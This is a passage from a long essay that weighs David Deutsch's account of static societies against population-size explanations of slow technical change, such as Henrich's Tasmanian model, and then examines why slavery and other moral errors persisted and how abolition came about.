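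Deutsch could reply that fear of spirits has the same effect as punishment, or that modern foragers are a poor guide to Ice Age ones. Either reply would need its own evidence. Otherwise any upbringing, however gentle, could be interpreted as coercive, and the theory would be unfalsifiable.

The beginnings of modern science are also hard to explain on this view. Galileo's and Newton's contemporaries grew up in societies where schoolmasters routinely beat boys. Deutsch himself says that child-rearing is one of the areas where anti-rational memes are still strongest. If so, the scientific revolution happened before people changed how they treated children, and severe coercion in childhood did not prevent it. The selective version of the theory can accommodate this, provided that the beatings left curiosity about nature intact.

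Another test is how adults behave when their circumstances change. People who grew up unable to depart from custom should cling to it, in visible distress, even when something better comes along. The Cheyenne farmed in settled villages until the eighteenth century, and became mounted bison hunters within a few generations of getting horses. People brought up in the old way began this change, which required the Cheyenne to change their work, homes and government.

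## Other explanations of slow technical change

A lack of horses probably held the Cheyenne back more than custom did. If most slow change has ordinary causes like this, we can learn little about criticism from static societies. The most developed rival to Deutsch's theory is that slow change comes from a shortage of people. A small community with plenty of good ideas and no taboo against them can still lose its difficult skills because too few people are learning them.

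### Skill lost in copying

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich put this into a mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In the model, *N* people in a community learn a skill such as making fishing nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most make worse nets than hers, because they can see what she does but have to work out the rest for themselves. A few make better ones, through luck or experiment.

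Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak, the most common result, lies α below the skill of the person they copied, and β measures how widely the results spread.

Suppose the peak for the present generation is at *a*. The average skill is then *a* + 0.577β, and the best of *N* people has, on average, a skill of *a* + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. So the best person is ahead of the average by β ln *N*. The next generation copies that person and ends up, on average, α − 0.577β below her. The change in average skill is the lead minus the loss:

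Δ*z* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which gives a threshold population of

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. With 2,000 learners, average skill rises by 1.2β per generation, and with 300 it falls by 0.7β. The threshold rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill, from about 83 learners when α is five times β to about 4,550 when it is nine times β. A community can therefore improve at easy skills while losing hard ones. A larger β lowers the threshold, because learners who make more varied mistakes give the next generation more to choose from.

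This obstacle would hardly affect AIs that copy one another's files exactly. Their α and β are both zero, so they lose nothing, and a single stored copy is enough to preserve a skill. (Some loss returns if developers instead train a new system on an older one's output.) But exact copying also preserves mistakes, and with no spread in results, the formula gives no improvement. Any progress has to come from deliberate experiment, and a million identical copies that all try the same thing add no more variety than one.

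### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net.

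Archaeologists have found that the islanders' ancestors made some things that later islanders did not. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago, shortly after fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites. Stone tools, however, became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

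About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill. By his formula, 1,000 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to 7.5. If 4,000 learners had been in contact before the sea rose, they could have maintained skills with α/β up to 8.9. Skills with ratios between those values would have improved before the sea rose and decayed afterward.

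Other researchers had suggested that such tools were not worth having in a cold maritime climate. In reply, Henrich cites Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is ten degrees further from the equator than Tasmania. The people there hunted much the same animals as the Tasmanians, but they had bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes with paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

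Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute what the Tasmanians lost. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact the islanders are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building seaworthy canoes and learning long songs and dances, all of which are harder. If they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, Henrich's model does not explain the loss. They may also never have fished, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished.

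The criticism weakens the claim of technological decline in Tasmania more than it weakens the contrast with the mainland. Many of the missing tools may never have reached Tasmania. If so, the islanders were slow to add new skills, and their small population could explain that too.

The Tasmanians' refusal to eat fish fits Deutsch's theory better. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were astonished at the size of the visitors' catches and disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Forgetting how to make fishing spears would not explain refusing fish that others had caught, so the refusal looks like a custom. But the same people readily accepted other things the visitors offered and quickly took up European practices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their upbringing left them generally unable to depart from custom.

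### Density, contact and toolkits

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Powell, Shennan and Thomas extended the model to many groups that exchange members. In their simulations, 100 groups began with the same level of skill. Children learned first from a parent and then had a chance to learn from a more skilled adult. After 100 generations, skill was higher where groups lived closer together or people moved further between them. Adding groups beyond about 50 made little difference. On this account, skill depends more on a learner's contacts than on the total population.

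Powell and his co-authors then compared the theory with the dates at which art, ornaments and complex tools became common in different regions. They used genetic data to estimate that Europe's effective population (roughly, the number of people who had children) was about 2,900 when this happened there 45,000 years ago. Sub-Saharan Africa would have reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, not long before shell beads and engraved ochre appear. The Middle East and North Africa also fit fairly well. Southern Asia does not, because it reached that density about 52,000 years ago but the finds begin only about 30,000 years ago. The genetic data also showed no fall in population when the early African innovations disappeared, though they note that their method could have missed a temporary crash.

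The estimate for Europe ranges from 280 to 16,000, which is too wide to support a strong conclusion. Vaesen and colleagues add that, according to newer genetic estimates, populations were shrinking at the time of the African innovations and were at a historic low at the time of the European ones.

Population figures are better for living and recently described societies. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) studied the equipment that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea at the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a baited crab trap scored 16. Larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But Yap had 43 types for fewer than 5,000 people, while the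 Trobriand Islands had 19 for about 8,000. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same overall pattern in 40 farming and herding groups.

Such correlations do not show whether population growth or better technology came first, since better fishing gear also feeds more people. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) expect larger populations to produce more inventions and inventions to allow populations to grow. Large societies also have more specialists, who get better at a craft because they practise it all day.

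Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, on Pacific islanders and on small-scale food producers, supported population size as a cause. In four of the other six, the complexity of people's technology correlated only with the risk of running short of food. Headcounts may be a poor measure of how many people a forager can learn from. But the evidence for the theory so far comes mainly from farmers, herders and fishers, while everyone foraged in the period it is most needed to explain.

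### Do people copy the best?

The model also depends on learners copying the most skilled person. Vaesen tried other rules in simulations for *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and the later article. When learners copied whatever was most common, or copied only their parents, population size made no difference to skill. When they copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mostly from their parents.

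Henrich had considered that people also learn from their parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula gives change *p* times as fast and the same threshold. His result therefore requires only that people occasionally copy the best person. Field studies in Fiji and Siberia suggest that some people do this after first learning at home.

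Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, doubt that small groups are short of talent. If skill follows a bell curve, a group of 500 has about ten people in the top 2 per cent. The model depends on how far the best person exceeds the average, not on the number of experts, but a version of their objection still holds. On a bell curve, the best of 500 people stands about 3.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 5,000 about 3.7, so having ten times as many people helps only a little.

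Some researchers think foragers make complicated tools when the tools are worth the effort. People who stay in one area and would go hungry if a hunt failed make elaborate equipment, while those who can move on when food runs out carry simple tools. This explanation would also apply to AIs, which could leave an idea undeveloped for as long as developing it seemed not worth the effort.

In *Exceptions to the rule*, Steiner (2020) discusses four peoples, including the Hadza of East Africa and the !Kung, who ridicule or shun anyone who accumulates success and prestige, so no one person becomes the model for everyone else. Steiner thinks these peoples chose equality over accumulating techniques and in some cases deliberately gave up elaborate ways of getting food. If so, a social rule can slow technical change just as a small population can. AIs could be in a similar position if they couldn't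 tell which of them had the best methods, or if they had a rule against favouring those AIs.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the number of people a learner copies while keeping everything else the same. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2013) asked students to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar editing software. Each student passed written advice and the finished picture to the next "generation". Over ten generations, performance improved greatly among students who could learn from five predecessors but not among those who had only one.

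A similar experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), the planes flew further over the generations when each person could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. People working alone improved about as much as those who learned from one person. The researchers suspect that studying several designs overloaded people's memories. This limit might affect AIs less, since they can compare many designs at once.

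More contact can also lead a group to settle too early on one approach. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students play a computer game in groups of six. The students mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. Certain mixtures gave them a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. These discoveries followed two separate lines, and to get beyond the third step on either line, a player needed the third ingredient from both.

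In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw one another's results after each of the 72 rounds. In the other half, Derex and Boyd divided each group into three pairs. For the first 36 rounds, each player saw only their partner's results, and then players took turns making short visits to other pairs.

The fully connected groups did better at first, because everyone adopted each good discovery almost at once. But they stopped exploring the other line, which looked worse in the short run. None of the 12 found both third-step ingredients. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. If how the groups were connected had made no difference, a difference this large would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

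The players could learn a recipe perfectly by clicking on it, so the game left out the copying losses that Henrich's model depends on. In that respect, the players were more like AIs than like Stone Age toolmakers. AIs that shared every result immediately might also abandon promising lines of work too soon, even if there were many of them. They could avoid this by working in separate teams for a time.

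Outside the laboratory, isolation has its own disadvantages. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) concludes that a moderate degree of separation is best for accumulating culture. Very small groups may not last long enough to benefit. In 2025, Eleanor Scerri and colleagues reported that hunter-gatherers had crossed about 100 kilometres of open sea to Malta by 8,500 years ago. *Life on the edge*, a study of whether such an island could support a lasting population, warns that small isolated groups risk dying out as well as losing cultural variety.

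### Climate, writing and poverty

The climate may have made farming impossible until about 11,700 years ago, as Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued in 2001. During the last ice age, average temperatures could change sharply within decades, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than before the Industrial Revolution, which slowed plant growth. Once the climate settled, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years. This is good evidence for the climate explanation, because it is hard to see why unconnected societies would all have relaxed their customs at about the same time. However, nobody seems to have farmed during an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, perhaps because there were too few people or they had not yet learned enough about plants. The climate also can't explain slow change in the past 10,000 years. It would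 not limit AIs in this way, though they would depend on a steady supply of electricity and chips.

Before writing, a technique lasted only as long as somebody alive knew it. In Henrich's terms, a written record lowers α and lets people learn from the dead. It helps less with skills that are hard to put into words. Medieval monks kept copying the Roman architect Vitruvius's account of concrete, but builders mostly stopped making concrete the Roman way. The Inca ran an empire of perhaps ten million people with knotted cords instead of script. AIs would not face this obstacle, since they can store complete records of what they do, but somebody would still have to consult those records to correct errors.

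Poverty can make it sensible to reject an improvement. Suppose a family's usual seed fails one year in fifty, and a new variety yields a fifth more on average but fails one year in ten. If the family has no savings and would starve after one failed harvest, its chance of surviving ten years is 82 per cent with the old seed and 35 per cent with the new. The political scientist James Scott called this way of choosing "safety first" in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976). A visitor could easily mistake it for blind obedience to custom.

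AIs could usually test an idea on a copy or in a simulation, where failure would waste only computing time. They could not do this with a change to something they all share, such as the rules they live under, because they would have no second civilization to test it on. Caution about such changes could therefore persist even among rich AIs. Among humans, poverty explains the caution of peasants better than that of kings and landowners, who could survive a failed harvest on one field.

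### Large empires as the test case

If a shortage of people was the obstacle, we should see different things from what we would see if people suppressed criticism.

| What to look at | If numbers were the obstacle | If suppressed criticism was |
|---|---|---|
| Large populations in close contact | They change quickly | They may hardly change |
| Ideas that stay the same longest | The hardest to copy | Those that custom or authority protects, even if simple |
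| A useful idea from abroad | People adopt it if they can learn it | People refuse it where it threatens custom |
| Censorship eases but the population stays the same | The pace stays the same | The pace increases |

Large, literate, long-lived empires are the best test of Henrich's population explanation, since they had far more people than his thresholds require. China had roughly 100 million people around 1100, under the Song dynasty, and about 400 million by 1850. By Henrich's formula, four times as many learners should have sped up improvement by 1.4β per generation. But most historians think major inventions became rarer after the Song. England, where industrialization began, had only about five million people in 1700.

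A defender of the numbers theory can reply that *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, and that English inventors exchanged books and letters with much of Europe. This is reasonable, but the defender then needs to measure *N* without relying on how inventive a society was. Otherwise the theory is as circular as calling a custom anti-rational because it lasted.

Derex and Boyd's experiment suggests another explanation. Europe consisted of many states in partial contact, so different approaches could develop side by side. But these divisions also protected critics. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's books, a publisher in Leiden brought out his last one in 1638. We therefore can't tell from the European case whether variety or freedom to criticize mattered more.

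A better test compares different fields within one empire, where population, writing and wealth are the same. Ancient Egypt had a few million people and a written language for some three thousand years. If only one Egyptian in a thousand learned a craft, that craft had two or three times as many learners as Henrich estimates for Tasmania. Egyptians adopted the horse-drawn chariot, a complicated foreign machine, within a few generations of encountering it. Yet temple artists drew the human figure by much the same conventions for over two thousand years. Plato, who wanted to stop change, praised the Egyptians in the *Laws* for forbidding their painters to innovate.

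Those artists were able to draw differently. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten replaced the old gods with a single sun god, and his artists adopted a very different style within his 17-year reign. After he died, his successors restored the old gods, and artists returned to most of the old conventions within about a generation. Egypt still had its population and its writing when this happened. Akhenaten's changes fit Deutsch's claim that successful departures from custom in static societies began with the privileged, although he imposed them by decree and not through open criticism.

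One empire's art is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. For the Stone Age, when people were few and the climate was harsh, Henrich's explanation, population size, and the climate both remain at least as plausible as Deutsch's. But population size explains little about morals. A rule against beating servants is much easier to learn than a 14-step method for making arrows, and even a very small community has enough people to remember it.

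## Why moral errors outlast the arguments against them

Athens in the fourth century BC had enough people to remember a simple moral argument, and it had the kind of critical tradition that Popper valued. Some Greeks asked which customs were natural and which were conventional, applied the question to slavery, and decided that slavery was unjust. Yet slavery stayed legal in much of the world for more than two thousand years, so correcting moral errors must take more than a critical tradition.

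### Slavery in classical Athens

Athenian slaves were their owners' property. Bernard Williams's *Shame and Necessity* (1993) describes how owners could use them for sex and break up their families, and how courts accepted a slave's evidence only if it was given under torture. But slaves also worked beside free people. Records give the status of 86 workmen who built the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis. Of these, 24 were citizens, 42 were resident foreigners and 20 were slaves, and everyone on a daily wage got the same pay.

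A free person captured in war or by raiders could become a slave overnight, which made it hard to believe that slaves were a different kind of human being. The orator Alcidamas declared that "nature never made anyone a slave". A generation later, Aristotle reported in *Politics* that many jurists rejected the rule that captives belong to the victors. He also described people who held that only convention made one man a slave and another free, and that all slavery was unjust because masters ruled by force.

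Aristotle tried to answer the arguments against slavery. He thought that cities would need slaves unless somebody invented tools that could work unaided. But he saw that this didn't settle who should be a slave. He also had to answer the charge that slavery rested on force. In his physics, a thing behaves naturally when nothing compels it, as when a stone falls, and anyone capable of living as a free person would have to be compelled to live as a slave. So his defense required that slavery suit some people. He claimed that these natural slaves cannot plan for themselves. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) explains, he concluded that slavery was good for them because they would choose badly if left alone.

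This answer fails because Aristotle himself had to grant that slaves could understand instructions and that nature often gave them the bodies of free men. Bernard Williams thinks that few Greeks believed it. He argues that most of them considered slavery "not just, but necessary". They saw enslavement as a disaster and thought its victims had good reason to complain. But they could not imagine keeping the life they valued without slaves, so they hardly ever asked whether the institution was just. Later writers looked for consolation instead. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote that a master owns only the slave's body, and that the soul stays free.

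If Bernard Williams is right, Popper's closed society is a poor model for Greek slavery. Popper thought rulers in such a society saw slavery as part of nature, but Greek slave-owners knew they relied on force. Popper's account fits Greek attitudes to women better. Most Greeks thought a woman's role was natural, though Euripides' Medea complains about it and Plato wanted to let able women govern.

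Bernard Williams also holds that the Greeks could have condemned slavery using ideas they already had. That supports step 3 of the universal-explainer argument, because explanation could expose the error and did so for a few people. Slavery was protected by the largely factual belief that civilized life was impossible without it. Nobody tested this belief, and the free Greeks who could have tested it had strong reasons not to. Aristotle conceded elsewhere in the *Politics* that farms could manage with other kinds of labour.

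### How legal slavery ended

Most of the major legal changes came within a single century.

| Year | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | Haiti | Former slaves, who had risen in 1791, won independence from France |
| 1807 | British Empire | Parliament banned the slave trade after a twenty-year campaign |
| 1833 | British Empire | Parliament voted to end slavery in most colonies and to pay the owners £20 million |
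| 1848 | French colonies | A revolutionary government ended slavery, which Napoleon had restored in 1802 |
| 1865 | United States | The Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery after the Civil War |
| 1888 | Brazil | Parliament ended slavery after many slaves had walked off the plantations |
| 1981 | Mauritania | A military government issued the last national ban |

Historians have argued most about Britain, because it gave up the slave trade while the trade was flourishing. In 1787, twelve men in London, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish it. Few of their moral arguments were new. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, stresses how wide the gap is between thinking something wrong and acting on it. He compares eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with present-day attitudes to meat. Many people who eat meat know that farming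 is cruel, he says, but they carry on because everyone does. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah found that duelling and footbinding also continued long after people had condemned them. According to The New York Review of Books, he thinks people gave up these practices because their ideas of honour changed.

In Brown's account, the American Revolution narrowed the gap for slavery. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. Each side wanted to discredit the other, but by making these accusations both admitted that there was something to be blamed for. After the war, opposing the trade also became useful to people with other aims. Quakers could use it to show what set them apart, and evangelicals could use it to make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's most important organizer, was in his twenties and wanted to make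 his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made the campaigners insincere.

Religion alone cannot explain the turn against slavery, because Christians had owned slaves for well over a thousand years. According to Ryrie's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), Protestants had long agreed that slavery was a tolerable evil, but when some began to attack it, others defended it more idealistically than before. Bernard Williams similarly argues that people needed racial theories of slavery only once somebody had asked whether slavery was just. Criticism of a moral error can therefore lead its defenders to invent better excuses, at least for a time.

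The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain abandoned slavery because its West Indian colonies were in decline and free trade had become more attractive. Economic historians tested the claim of decline in the 1970s and mostly rejected it. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) persuaded most of the field that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade, though his *Antislavery Debates* (2011) cites some who still defend the claim of decline. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying.

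Economic interests still affected who resisted. Brown points out that an English shopkeeper lost nothing by signing a petition, since the slaves and the plantations were overseas. Hundreds of thousands of people signed. In the United States, where slaveholders were a large part of the political class, the same question led to civil war. Rael's *Eighty-Eight Years* (2015) dates the end of American slavery from Vermont's ban in 1777 to 1865.

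Slave revolts were decisive in Haiti but seem to have mattered little in Britain before 1807. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies past social movements for lessons on helping animals, reports that opponents of abolition mentioned the danger of uprisings far more often than supporters did. Revolts mattered more to the Act of 1833. Drescher notes that the leaders of the risings in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 tried to limit violence and negotiate, which won them sympathy in Britain. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) finds that members of Parliament for English and Welsh constituencies were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies with revolts. Perhaps the revolts made slaves a riskier investment and so gave owners an economic reason to accept abolition.

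No single cause explains all the dates in the table. The argument against slavery was available in Aristotle's time, so it cannot explain why change came when it did. But the British petitioners, who had nothing to gain, probably would not have signed without that argument.

### Was abolition contingent?

The philosopher William MacAskill claims in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. Wyman-McCarthy traces this claim largely to Brown's research in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023). Brown emphasizes the unusual moment after the American Revolutionary War, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists such as Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who spent decades shaming other Quakers for owning slaves.

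Their main evidence is that no lasting movement against slavery itself had arisen before. Earlier critics had objected to particular practices without trying to end slavery everywhere. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for instance, challenged the enslavement of Native Americans in the sixteenth century. Later abolitions are weak evidence of how likely the first movement was, because Britain pressed other governments to do the same. Brown even claims that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, though Haiti is a clear exception.

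Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits abolition to moral pioneers who changed people's minds. That leaves out the leaders of the Haitian revolution, the American Civil War and the money that persuaded British slave owners to give way. It also neglects the many cultures that did without slavery. England was one of them for centuries. About a tenth of the people recorded in Domesday Book, a survey made in 1086, were slaves, and by 1200 there were hardly any, though many people were serfs. No mass movement brought this about, and the English stopped enslaving one another without concluding that slavery was wrong. British ships later carried about three million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic.

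Others think that modern conditions would have ended slavery anyway. Brown thinks the best version of this argument relies on the spread of voting, which gave power to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but too poor to own slaves. He is less convinced that industry would have made slaves useless, since they have also served as soldiers, officials, household servants and concubines. Germany's conduct in the Second World War supports his doubt, because it put more than ten million foreigners to forced labour, many of them in modern factories.

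The long delay before abolition could reflect either a small, constant chance of correction or one that rose late. About 87 generations separate Aristotle from the Act of 1833. If the chance of correction was 0.8 per cent in each generation, slavery had an even chance of lasting that long. But the chance may have been almost zero until printing, wider voting and cheap travel raised it sharply. In that case, somebody would probably have started a movement soon after 1787 if Clarkson's friends had not. Brown's evidence gives stronger support to the claim that the movement need not have begun when it did than to the claim that slavery could have lasted for ever.

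Step 4 gets little support whether or not abolition was contingent. If it was contingent, universal explainers might still legally keep slaves today. If it was bound to follow from industry and elections, people corrected the error only after their circumstances changed, and the ability to reason about it had not been enough.

### What blocks moral progress

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks moral errors persist mainly because some people go unheard. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes morality as something people invented to reduce the conflicts that arise when they care too little about one another. In his reconstruction, it began in small bands whose adults discussed their rules on roughly equal terms. Larger societies excluded slaves, women and foreigners from the discussion, so their complaints no longer counted as problems to solve. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher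 adds that people can also be brought up to accept a role that harms them, so they don't complain. His remedy is a conversation that includes everyone affected, uses the best available information, and requires each participant to take the others' situations seriously.

Brown's history partly supports him. Brown says the British abolitionists took little interest in what the slaves wanted. The movement succeeded without an inclusive conversation, but the result favoured those who had been included. Parliament compensated the owners but not the slaves. It also required most of the slaves to keep working without pay for their former owners for much of the week, under a scheme called apprenticeship that lasted until 1838.

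In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell trace the obstacle to how people react to danger. They argue that humans evolved to develop different moral attitudes in different environments. People learn to restrict their concern to their own group when disease, raiding or hunger make strangers dangerous. They can extend it to foreigners and even to animals when life is secure and institutions let strangers cooperate safely. This wider concern is therefore fragile, and can shrink when conditions worsen or when politicians persuade people that an outside group is a threat.

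This helps explain why moral gains can be reversed, but security was plainly not enough to end slavery. Brown points out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. Comfortable slaveholders had little to fear from disease-bearing strangers, and they brought slaves into their homes. Their wealth gave them the leisure to question whether they should keep slaves, but it also gave them a reason to keep them.

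The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attributes the persistence of moral errors to power. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people who can impose rules on others come to believe that the rules are fair, and that thinking harder does not cure this bias because it affects their thinking. She sees a bias in how differently the French philosopher Condorcet treated women and slaves. He held that women should have equal rights immediately, but although he also held that slavery violated the rights of slaves, he proposed to free them gradually, over decades, to spare the economy and the owners. Anderson (2015) examines the American debate over slavery and finds that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to move people whose status depended on it.

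She compares moral inquiry with medicine. Researchers test drugs in trials where neither doctor nor patient knows who got the real drug, because both may see what they hope to see. She thinks the corresponding safeguard in morals is contention, meaning actions such as protests, strikes, boycotts and escapes that challenge a rule and make it hard to carry on as usual. Slaves who ran away or broke their tools showed that they did not accept the rules.

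Anderson's account fits Haiti and the American South very well, but it fits Britain less well because most of the petitioners there were not victims of slavery. It also implies that victims who cannot organize a protest have little hope of relief, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to children and animals, mostly because other people took up their cause. These laws tend to be weakest where cruelty is profitable. The main federal animal welfare law in the United States, for example, does not cover animals that farmers raise for food. People sometimes correct a moral error on behalf of its victims, but they seem to do it much more readily when they have to give up little.

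The three accounts are mostly compatible, because an excluded group usually lacks power, and fear makes it easier to exclude people. They differ more over remedies. Kitcher's remedy depends on people being willing to listen, and Anderson gives good reasons to think that those who benefit from an error often won't listen until somebody makes the error work against their interests.

### Judging the past by our own morals

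Calling slavery an error may seem to assume that our own morals are correct. An Athenian brought to the present might think that morals had declined. If all we can say is that later people disagreed with earlier ones, the history of slavery shows moral change but not correction.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging how people changed their minds. If they learned something or removed a source of bias, we have some reason to trust the outcome, whatever we thought beforehand. The test assumes that it is better to know the facts and hear from the people affected. But a defender of slavery would find these assumptions hard to reject openly, since defenders usually claimed to know what slaves wanted.

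Bernard Williams argues that the Greeks' own beliefs about force and bad luck were enough to condemn slavery, without any appeal to modern values. This argument works less well for the position of women, which Greek men mostly did not see as arbitrary.

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can restate the question in terms of preferences. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that instead of the correct moral view, people can speak of the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. An error is then a view that its holder would give up on reflection. But different people might reflect equally well and reach different views, so this version gives less support to the idea that all universal explainers would eventually agree.

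These replies don't imply that we are right about everything. They justify more confidence that slavery was wrong than that our own settled customs are right, and some of those customs may look as bad to our descendants as slavery does to us. A custom may also have lasted because it is good, so its persistence is evidence of error only if we have some independent reason to think it wrong.

### Foragers who restrained bullies

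Some small societies seem to have been good at correcting one moral error, domination. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm notes that humans and the other African apes all show some tendency to dominate, yet nomadic foragers rarely have powerful chiefs. He concludes that the weak combine against the strong. If a man gives orders or boasts about his hunting, people first gossip about him and ridicule him. If he persists, they ignore him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him or persuade his own relatives to do it. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. In an earlier survey of 48 small-scale societies, he found such methods on several continents, and he thinks people used them for tens of thousands of years before farming.

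If Boehm is right, prehistoric people knew what domination was, disliked it and acted together to prevent it, so it is misleading to picture them as passively obeying custom. But in most of his cases, people were enforcing a rule they already had. A band can humble a bully and restore the old arrangement without its members questioning any of their norms.

The Enga, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, are a better example of people who noticed a problem with their rules and changed them, and they did so without writing or philosophers. They had long paid compensation to allies who lost men in their wars. According to oral histories that Polly Wiessner and Akii Tumu collected, they later began paying their enemies as well, which made it easier to end a war.

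These cases count against any claim that static societies never corrected moral errors. They give less support to step 4, because the corrections did not always last. Farmers with fields and stored grain could not walk away from a bully as easily as foragers could, and many of their descendants lived under kings. Correction was also unusually easy in a forager band because, unlike in an Athenian silver mine, everyone knew the bully, most of them suffered from his behaviour, and together they were stronger than he was.

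### How moral correction differs from scientific correction

Moral errors about how to treat a group are especially likely to harm people who have no say. A slaveholder who wrongly believes that slavery is just harms his slaves rather than himself, and the law prevents them from correcting his mistake. A navigator who trusts a bad chart, by contrast, may wreck his own ship, so he has a strong reason to want a better chart. Scientific errors can also harm other people, as when a doctor bleeds a patient who needs the blood.

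Moral errors are also more likely than scientific ones to profit the people who defend them. By 1860, slaves in the United States were worth about three billion dollars on the market, more than the country's railways and factories combined. By contrast, astronomers who gave up the search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit lost some pride and a few years' work. The difference is one of degree, because profit also slows the correction of scientific errors. Tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades after their own scientists had accepted it. But other researchers did not need the companies' permission to count the deaths, whereas in a slave society the owners often made the laws and controlled what slaves could say in public.

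Moral claims can be tested, but the tests are harder to agree on. Southern slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Anderson replies that a steady stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This was an unusually clear natural experiment, but in 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright explained it away by claiming that slaves who ran away had a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. The Azande protected their oracle in much the same way when they blamed its errors on bad poison, but unlike the slaveholders, they were not also protecting their income.

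Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a set of experiments in living, in which people tried out a new rule and found out whether they could accept the results. Many British abolitionists had predicted that free workers would produce more sugar than slaves, but in Jamaica production fell by roughly half within a few years of full freedom. Many workers had left the plantations to grow food on land of their own, and others refused to work the hours their former masters demanded. Planters took the fall in production as proof that emancipation had failed. Judging it by sugar alone ignored what freed people wanted, which was the same mistake that had kept slavery going. Anderson argues that by contesting the terms of their work, freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned for them.

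## What static societies refute and what they leave standing

Slaves appear in the oldest surviving law code, which a Sumerian king issued in about 2100 BC. The last country to ban slavery did so in 1981, some 160 generations later. Supporters of the universal-explainer argument can cite the ban and critics can cite the delay, but these facts bear on different steps of the argument.

### The first three steps

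Static societies don't refute step 1, that humans are universal explainers. They would count against it if their members had been unable to follow the criticisms that later people made, and nothing in the evidence suggests they were. These people lacked knowledge. Deutsch supposes that people before the Enlightenment thought in terms of pride, manliness and fear. He told Patel that somebody who thinks this way would have to learn many features of our civilization besides its language to understand quantum computers, but he thinks they could.

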